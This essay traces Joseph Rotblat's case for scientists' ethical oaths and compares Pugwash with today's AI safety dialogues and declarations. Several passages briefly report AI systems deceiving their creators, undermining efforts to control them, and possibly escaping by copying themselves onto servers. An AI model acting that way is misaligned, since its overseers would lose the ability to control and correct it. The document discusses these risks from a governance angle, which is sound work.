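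In his lecture, Rotblat asked whether any scientist should work on weapons of mass destruction, and answered by reading out in full a statement by Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe, then 88, had issued it for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima. He was relieved that nobody had used nuclear weapons since the war, but horrified that countries had built a hundred times more of them than anyone at Los Alamos had imagined. He called on all scientists in all countries to stop creating, developing, improving and manufacturing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Rotblat added that the arms race would be over if everyone heeded this call.

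This is true almost by definition, but it depends on everyone refusing. A laboratory that loses one physicist can usually hire another, so the person who leaves may give up a career without slowing the work, much as the Manhattan Project carried on without Rotblat. Because weapons laboratories are secret, a scientist who refuses also cannot check whether scientists on the other side have refused too, and anyone who believes in deterrence will think it dangerous to go first. Rotblat had reasoned much like this himself in 1939.

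Rotblat's account of his colleagues at Los Alamos shows why few people refuse. Curiosity, the hope of ending the war and fear for their careers kept even the troubled ones at work. He was harsher about Cold War scientists. In *Science and Humanity in the 21st Century* (1999), an essay for the Nobel Prize website, he wrote that they kept designing new weapons mainly to satisfy "their inflated egos" or for the thrill of exploring new technical ideas. In a talk from about 2003, *Science and Human Values*, he said that some weapons scientists might be thinking of national security but that the vast majority were not. As evidence, he quoted the bomb designer Theodore Taylor on the "intense exhilaration" of the work.

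One designer's remark is weak evidence of the motives of thousands of people. If Rotblat was right, most weapons scientists were enjoying themselves too much to listen to Bethe's appeal, but even if he was wrong, many of them sincerely believed that they were protecting their country and would have felt a duty to stay.

Bethe claimed less than Rotblat did. He wrote that individual scientists could "influence this process" by withholding their skills. That claim is easier to defend, because a laboratory short of specialists will work more slowly. Even if every scientist refused, the existing warheads would remain.

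Whistleblowing is different because it can take only one person. Rotblat said that when governments or companies hide the purpose of research, scientists have a duty to expose it, and he warned that they might suffer greatly for it. His example was Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician who discovered that the Dimona plant, where he worked, was secretly producing plutonium for nuclear weapons. Vanunu resigned and made this public. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent most of them in solitary confinement. Rotblat said in Oslo that Vanunu had suffered enough, and later called for laws to give whistleblowers immunity.

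### A loyalty to mankind

Rotblat did not think that getting rid of nuclear weapons would be enough. He told his third audience, the citizens of all countries, that the weapons could not be disinvented and that great powers in a serious confrontation would be tempted to build them again. He still thought a world without them would be safer, because the dispute might be settled in the time it took to rebuild them. He did not discuss the risk that rebuilding would become a race, in which the first country to finish would have a brief monopoly and a reason to use its weapons before its rival caught up.

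His answer was to abolish war. He said people would need a new loyalty to mankind, on top of their loyalties to family and nation. He argued that abolishing war was not a utopian dream, because war was already inconceivable within the European Union, and he wanted to extend such regions to cover the major powers. He offered no plan for doing so, only the hope that travel and modern communications were already drawing people together.

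By 1999 Rotblat was more guarded, writing in the essay for the Nobel website that loyalty to mankind would take a long process of education and "may be a long time in coming". Until then, society would have to put some restraint on research in the natural sciences. He wanted scientists to do this themselves through a code of conduct, with the oath as a stopgap until the world gave up war.

### A pledge for graduates

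The idea was older than the lecture. Underwood traces it in *Joseph Rotblat* (2009) to Ludwik Wertenstein, the professor whom Rotblat had consulted in Warsaw about the bomb. Wertenstein taught him that scientists always bear responsibility for the consequences of their work. P. D. Smith notes in *Hippocratic oath for scientists?* (2007) that Bertolt Brecht had put such an oath into his play *Life of Galileo*. By 1987 the Institute for Social Inventions in London was circulating another oath for scientists, according to the Canadian group Science for Peace.

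In December 1997 British Pugwash held a meeting on science and responsibility at the Royal Society in London. The astronomer Martin Rees said there that nobody outside the weapons laboratories would have learned that the X-ray laser, an American weapons project, had failed if scientists had not informed Congress. In the discussion afterwards Rotblat called for an oath, and an audience member pointed out that Student Pugwash, the movement's US student organisation, already had one (*Nobel Prize winner calls for ethics oath*, Physics World, 1997).

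Rotblat adopted this text and, in *The social conscience of scientists* (1999), recommended it as an oath for science students to take when they graduate, after courses on the ethics of science. Those who take it promise to work for a better world, to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act, and not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment".

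Rotblat thought that nobody who took the pledge could go on to work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But the word "intended" allows such work, because a physicist who believes in deterrence intends to prevent harm. Rotblat himself could have taken this pledge in good conscience in 1939 and still worked on the bomb. In *The Pugwash Pledge*, Student Pugwash USA reads it more loosely than he did. Signers commit to thinking through the consequences of their work, but each decides which ethical considerations matter and what to do about them.

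Other pledges are stricter. People who take the Los Alamos Study Group's *Pledge to Renounce Weapons of Mass Destruction* promise never to take part in designing, testing, producing, maintaining or using such weapons, or in research that they have reason to believe others will use for them. This wording makes it harder to justify such work by good intentions, and probably puts off more people.

Rotblat had modest expectations for the oath. During his 1999 campaign, he repeatedly said that it would at least have "an important symbolic value" and that it might make young scientists more aware of the wider issues. He also acknowledged that it would hardly be binding, according to Times Higher Education's *Rotblat pushes for an ethics oath* (1999). Charles Gale, a physicist at McGill University in Montreal, agreed that scientists should be conscious of their role but told the McGill Reporter,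 in *At issue* (2000), that a pledge "will achieve little".

Medicine is a weaker precedent for the oath than Rotblat suggested. Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners, and American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated in the Tuskegee study, as D'Agostino (2022) recalls in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She adds that most medical schools do not require graduates to recite the Hippocratic oath. But doctors have stronger constraints than an oath, such as ethics committees that can stop a study and professional bodies that can take away a licence.

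Rotblat also proposed that national academies of science set up committees to review the possible long-term harms of research projects. The committees would begin with genetic engineering and use criteria agreed between countries. Later he suggested that science might need something like Britain's General Medical Council, which can stop a doctor from practising. He was thinking of scientists who keep publicising alarming findings after other researchers have shown them to be false.

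Student Pugwash USA says thousands of students signed its pledge in the 1990s and 2000s. The British version has far fewer online signatures. British Pugwash's sign-up page, *The Student / Young Pugwash Oath*, showed 53 names in July 2026. Neither Rotblat's essays nor Student Pugwash USA's account of the pledge cites any study of whether signers later behave differently. The American group has relaunched the pledge with eight to ten hours of study and an essay, and says it may ask people a year later whether the pledge changed anything they did. Their answers would be hard to interpret, because people who volunteer for that much study of ethics probably cared about the subject already.

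### Wolpert's objections

Lewis Wolpert, a developmental biologist at University College London, attacked the proposal in a July 2002 essay that the Nobel Prize website also published. He called the aims of the Student Pugwash pledge noble, but held that reliable scientific knowledge is morally neutral. In his view, if genes affect how people behave, that is just how the world is, and ethical questions arise only when someone uses the knowledge to make a product.

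Rotblat had already answered this in 1999, and he repeated the answer after Wolpert's essay without naming Wolpert. He argued that separating pure from applied science made sense when decades passed between a discovery and its use and different people did the two jobs. Now an application can follow immediately, often from the same laboratory, and in his view scientists who disown the likely results are avoiding responsibility for their own actions.

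Wolpert also argued that scientists cannot know where their work will lead. In the 1960s biologists put the nuclei of cells from developing frogs into eggs to find out whether genes are lost or permanently switched off as an embryo grows. The resulting frogs were clones, but cloning was not the purpose of the experiment. The example is a weak argument against the pledge, since the biologists intended no harm and could have signed it. It is a stronger argument against Rotblat's ethics committees, whose members would have had to foresee that a study of frog embryos would lead to cloning.

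Wolpert asked whether anyone would have praised Western scientists for refusing to build the bomb if Germany had then built one and won the war. Rotblat could hardly dismiss this question, because he had started work on the bomb for fear that Germany would build one. He had wanted the work to stop once that threat was gone, but an oath against all weapons research would not have let scientists decide according to the threat they faced.

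Wolpert also objected on democratic grounds. Scientists' ethical views may differ from the public's, so he thought they should make their work and its possible uses known and leave the decisions to elected representatives. A single scientist who turns down a job doesn't overrule the government, which can hire someone else. The objection applies most strongly if every scientist refuses, as Rotblat hoped, because together they would be overruling the government, but that is also the only case in which refusal would end the arms race.

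Rotblat and Wolpert were closer on secrecy. Wolpert wanted scientists to make public the possible applications of their work. A scientist in a secret weapons laboratory could do that only by disclosing secrets, as Vanunu did.

### Oaths for AI practitioners

In their foreword to Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018), company executives Brad Smith and Harry Shum asked whether coders might one day take a Hippocratic oath and answered, "That could make sense." Smith later said that the company had started to call for such an oath and that students around the world were designing their own versions, according to Microsoft's *Technology, ethics and the law*.

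Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, came across the suggestion and wrote a full oath in March 2018. He wanted universities to require students to recite it before graduating, according to VentureBeat's *For the sake of us all, AI practitioners need a Hippocratic oath*. Students would promise to prevent harm where they could and to remember that their software affects people's freedom, families and livelihoods.

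Four years later, D'Agostino found the field divided. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist then visiting Google, favoured an oath because AI researchers need no licence and may never meet the people their work affects most, though she expected it to be hard to implement. John Nosta, an adviser to Google Health, thought an oath was more a "feel good" tactic than a practical solution. The computer scientist Daniel Roy thought the analogy with medicine was too poor to guide AI research.

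Still, more oaths followed. Suskind (2025), in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, drafted a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Suskind, a surgeon, offered it as a starting point for people who know the field better. Engineers would promise, among other things, not to create tools that nobody can oversee, control or reverse. This is stricter than the Student Pugwash pledge because engineers could break it even while meaning well.

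Theologians and other academics at Oxford drafted an oath after engineers in the AI industry asked them for ethical guidance. Lyndon Drake, a college chaplain who works on the project, writes in *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* (2026) that most people in AI are not industry leaders but still have to make moral decisions in their daily work. In June 2026 the group was still taking comments on the oath and had not yet gathered people to profess it. It had first opened a companion letter for signature, OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI*, which had 97 confirmed signatories in May. The signatories undertake to "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience" and acknowledge that some people have little power to speak out, a weaker commitment than the duty to blow the whistle that Rotblat called for.

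Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University in New York, wants a profession to back the oath. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, and that they should set and police their own technical and ethical standards. She told Gosier (2026) in an October interview, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, that an engineer could then object to an order on professional grounds without having to resign.

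This would partly solve the problem with Bethe's appeal. A company could still replace an engineer who refused, but the replacement would also need a licence and have to meet the same standards. The scheme would work only where the licence was compulsory, and Sharma does not expect American laboratories to slow down unless rival countries agree to do the same.

Her article was still a draft in September 2024, when a witness mentioned it at a US Senate subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. Two years later she was still arguing for licensing, but she told Gosier that a licensing law would not be enough. Professions develop when their members can meet and share information freely, she said, and AI engineers would first need that freedom.

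## Calls for a Pugwash for AI, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé called for a new Pugwash movement for AI in their article *AI's Pugwash Moment*. Slaughter had been director of policy planning at the US State Department, and Chehadé had run ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses. They wanted scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI.

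Slaughter and Chehadé thought the movement would have to invent little, because governments and international bodies had already published scores of principles. Its main work would be to connect people, agree on measures and get them widely adopted. Their model was the loose network of self-governing bodies that keeps the internet running. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian authorities pressed ICANN, one of these bodies, to remove addresses ending in ".ru" from the internet's master directory, but ICANN refused. This is evidence that such a network can resist political pressure, but not that it could stop a company from building a dangerous system. Slaughter and Chehadé partly conceded the point, writing that the world would still need an institution with the power to make decisions and carry them out.

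By April 2024 Chehadé wanted something much smaller. In *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy* (2024), he proposed a conference of at most two dozen scientists from all the leading AI countries, free of commercial and political pressure. His model participant was Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely about AI. Chehadé did not mention the obvious parallel with Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos. The scientists would write safety rules, companies would adopt them voluntarily, and governments would pass laws only where necessary.

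This plan is more like another of Chehadé's examples, the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, than like Pugwash. At Asilomar, biologists agreed on safety guidelines for their own experiments with DNA, whereas the Pugwash scientists could not make rules for missiles and had to persuade governments. The Asilomar participants also had fewer political divisions to overcome. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, counted only 12 out of 139 from institutions in countries that were not then American allies. Chehadé's claim that Pugwash laid the foundations for non-proliferation treaties that saved the world goes well beyond the evidence.

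AI researchers have also invoked Pugwash. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites it as a famous example of scientists helping to reduce the role of nuclear arms, and recommends new venues where experts from many fields can talk openly about military AI. It also recommends that AI experts who want to take part learn how arms control specialists think about verification and deterrence.

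### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest working counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists about extreme risks from AI. Four scientists convened the first: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

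They met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Russell's research centre published their statement, with 19 signatories, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They wanted governments to register advanced models, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They also proposed "red lines". If an AI system crossed one, its developer would have to shut down every copy immediately. They said leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

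In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists, now including Hinton, defined the red lines. They wanted to prohibit developing AI systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable cyberattacks or the building of weapons of mass destruction.

Participants at the September 2024 meeting in Venice focused on enforcement. They proposed that developers should have to show their national authorities that a system would not cross the red lines, with stricter checks once its abilities passed an early-warning threshold. An international body would bring those authorities together. The participants also suggested that states give AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public, like the one doctors and lawyers have, which is similar to Sharma's licensing scheme.

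In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists discussed deception by AI systems. They said that some systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and tended to do so. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that countries could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists no later meeting, but other scientific exchanges have continued. One of them produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) in July 2026. Its topics include assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

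The link to Pugwash comes partly from the organisers. Fynn Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the Dialogues, and co-wrote the 2023 guide with Guest and Aird. They studied three precedents and relied most on Pugwash. The signatories in Beijing recalled, without naming Pugwash in that sentence, that scientific and governmental coordination had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" in the Cold War. Nathan Gardels made the comparison explicitly in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. He is hardly an outside observer, because he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting.

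Like Pugwash, the Dialogues hold private discussions, but each meeting has ended with a public statement. Guest and colleagues argued that American and Chinese developers might each neglect safety because they expect the other side to do the same, and that a joint statement shows both that experts in the other country are worried too. They also recommended keeping secret who said what, so that participants could speak freely.

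The evidence that any government acted on the statements is weak. The scientists met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and the organisers report that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements in drawing up policies and regulations. But Zhang is one of the conveners, and he named no particular policy. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites the Oxford and Beijing statements in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), but the citation shows only that people at the agency knew of them.

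In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, agreed to hold further talks about a hotline for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*. Three years earlier, experts at a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group had listed crisis hotlines among the measures that could build trust between rival states, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). But hotlines between rivals are an old idea, and Bessent and He may well have thought of one without scientists' advice.

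### Pugwash and the Rome assembly

Pugwash now includes emerging technologies in its mission, but its AI work is mostly about nuclear weapons. On 13 July 2026 it brought 20 specialists from science, law, geopolitics and industry to Rome and summarised their discussion in *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The participants thought that keeping a person "in the loop" was not enough when AI is used in nuclear decisions, because that person has only nominal control if the AI chooses what information they see, frames the options or leaves them too little time to think.

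The specialists also thought AI could help arms control, for example by analysing satellite images or identifying possible nuclear tests. But better surveillance could make nuclear forces more vulnerable, which would pressure leaders to decide quickly and encourage states to hide weapons.

Over the next three days Pugwash was an organising partner of a much larger event at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence near Rome. The physicians' group IPPNW and the Nobel Laureates Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War initiated it and the Vatican hosted it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that more than 200 people took part, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Pugwash's secretary general, Karen Hallberg,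 compared the moment to the dawn of the nuclear age, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026).

More than a dozen laureates signed the assembly's Rome Declaration on 16 July, according to Diaz-Maurin's *AI for peace* (2026). The text, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), has six principles and ends with the Russell-Einstein Manifesto's appeal to "remember your humanity". The participants called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, and for the verifiable elimination of nuclear weapons. They also asked governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible. They said no organisation should start fully automated self-improvement of AI systems without the means to monitor and halt it.

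The summary of the Pugwash workshop is more cautious, recommending that future governance focus on military uses of AI rather than try to regulate all AI development. Pugwash presents the summary as a range of views, not its own position, but people who met in Rome that week clearly had different ideas about what to control. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the Declaration "a useful starting point" whose practical value would depend on governments turning it into rules.

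The assembly resembled the large meeting with public resolutions that hardly anyone had wanted in response to Rotblat and Rabinowitch's questionnaire. Other AI scientists have issued public statements without meeting first. On 29 July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned in "Pacing the Frontier" that they might be close to automating AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling its pace. Kervin (2026) reports in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* that in October Bengio, Hinton and more than 400 colleagues called for AI models capable of hacking to be cut off from the internet by default.

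A public appeal can show politicians how many experts share a worry, but its signatories have already settled on their demand and do not hear the objections a rival could raise in a private meeting. Pugwash physicists needed several conversations to change their Soviet colleagues' minds about missile defence.

### How far the comparison holds

Gardels hopes that "disinterested scientists" can counter the companies and governments racing to build AI, but not everyone at the Dialogues is disinterested. The Safe AI Forum takes no money from AI companies, which spares it the kind of suspicion that Cyrus Eaton's support brought on Pugwash. But some signatories worked for companies that the proposed rules could restrict. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice.

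Pugwash physicists had divided loyalties too, since many of them advised governments. But few can have stood to lose a fortune if the arms race ended, whereas an AI researcher who owns shares in a leading company might lose one if the AI race ended. Excluding company staff would keep out many of the people who know the most advanced systems best, and participants in Pugwash's own workshop particularly welcomed the voices from industry. It would probably be better to admit company staff and have them disclose their financial interests. The Dialogues publish signatories' employers but not their shareholdings.

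AI scientists from rival countries can talk to each other roughly as easily as the Pugwash physicists could. Guest and colleagues recommend plenty of technical discussion, because technical questions more often have clear right answers and working on them together builds trust. They also warn that such discussion could spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems, and that employers who fear this may not let their staff attend. They suggest rules against sharing technical specifics.

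Governments disagree about what AI "safety" means. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) notes that the Chinese government defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security, while Western governments start from rights and democratic values. Chatham House still favours dialogue between scientists, who are more comfortable than politicians admitting uncertainty, but warns that some have political biases and that policymakers can co-opt them. The Dialogues avoid much of this disagreement by focusing on extreme risks that neither side would want, such as losing control of AI.

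Access to governments is more uneven than at Pugwash, where both sides had people with official connections. The organisers of the Dialogues report meetings with senior officials in China but none in the United States. Guest and colleagues expected the Chinese participants to be closer to their government than the Americans, as Soviet participants had been at Pugwash. This may limit what they can say, but it also means officials in Beijing are likely to hear about the discussion.

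American participants may have more trouble being heard. Guest and colleagues recall that Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash for fear of being accused of dealing with communist stooges, and warn that meeting Chinese scientists could damage careers today. American officials have also shown limited interest in international talks. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a 2026 session on AI governance where the United States took part only at working level and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

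Access to Washington would not be enough, because private companies do much of the AI development. The Pugwash specialists noted that these companies also influence which limits on AI people regard as realistic. The Dialogues have begun to reach these companies, since the scientists in Beijing and Shanghai met executives as well as officials.

The comparison is probably weakest on verification. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, yet negotiators in 1963 could not agree on how to police an underground test ban. A dangerous AI model is software that its owner can copy, and from outside it looks much like a harmless one. The specialists in Rome concluded that arms control models "cannot be transferred directly to AI", partly because it is a general-purpose technology. They expected AI to need several layers of rules, from binding prohibitions to voluntary standards, rather than a single treaty.

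A partial reply is that training an advanced model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, usually close together, so governments could register the chips' owners and look for large undeclared clusters. Guest and colleagues describe this scheme, and the scientists in Venice added independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into the chips. They also called for more research on verification, which suggests that they did not think the methods were ready. Counting chips would also show only that a company can train a powerful model, not whether the model deceives people.

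The Pugwash specialists thought governments should agree now that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, even if nobody can fully check compliance yet. Such a promise would still have some value, since every nuclear state has its own reasons not to let software start a war. A promise to slow AI development is different, because a country that cheated could get ahead.

By 1957 everyone had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Slaughter and Chehadé admitted in 2023 that AI's destructive capacity was "still more theoretical than real", and AI has caused no comparable disaster since. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), doubts that participants at AI conferences agree as deeply as they seem to. In consultations before the session that Brookings describes, most other groups ranked safety first,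 but governments ranked building their own AI capacity first. The Dialogues' consensus also partly reflects who was invited, as did the consensus at the first Pugwash conference.

But the danger has become less theoretical. Kahn describes a CNN report that the American military nearly seized a Chinese ship in 2026 because an AI-generated intelligence report wrongly suggested that it was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft with armed personnel had already taken off when someone caught the mistake. An incident like this gives both governments a reason to talk even if they disagree about whether AI could escape human control. Kahn doubts that a hotline would help much if an AI system did escape, for example by copying itself onto servers around the world.

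Pugwash was also slow. The ABM Treaty came eight years after the discussions of missile defence in 1964. Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist who chairs the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board, said in Rome that AI is "developing faster than humans can comprehend". If the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" are right that AI may soon automate its own development, a treaty that takes eight years could arrive far too late.

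The scientists in Venice answered this by proposing that governments agree on emergency measures in advance, however soon or late advanced AI arrives. The 1964 record is also more encouraging than the treaty's date, because the leading Soviet participant began to change his mind within a year. But scientists then met several times a year, whereas the Dialogues met four times in less than two years and their website shows nothing since July 2025.
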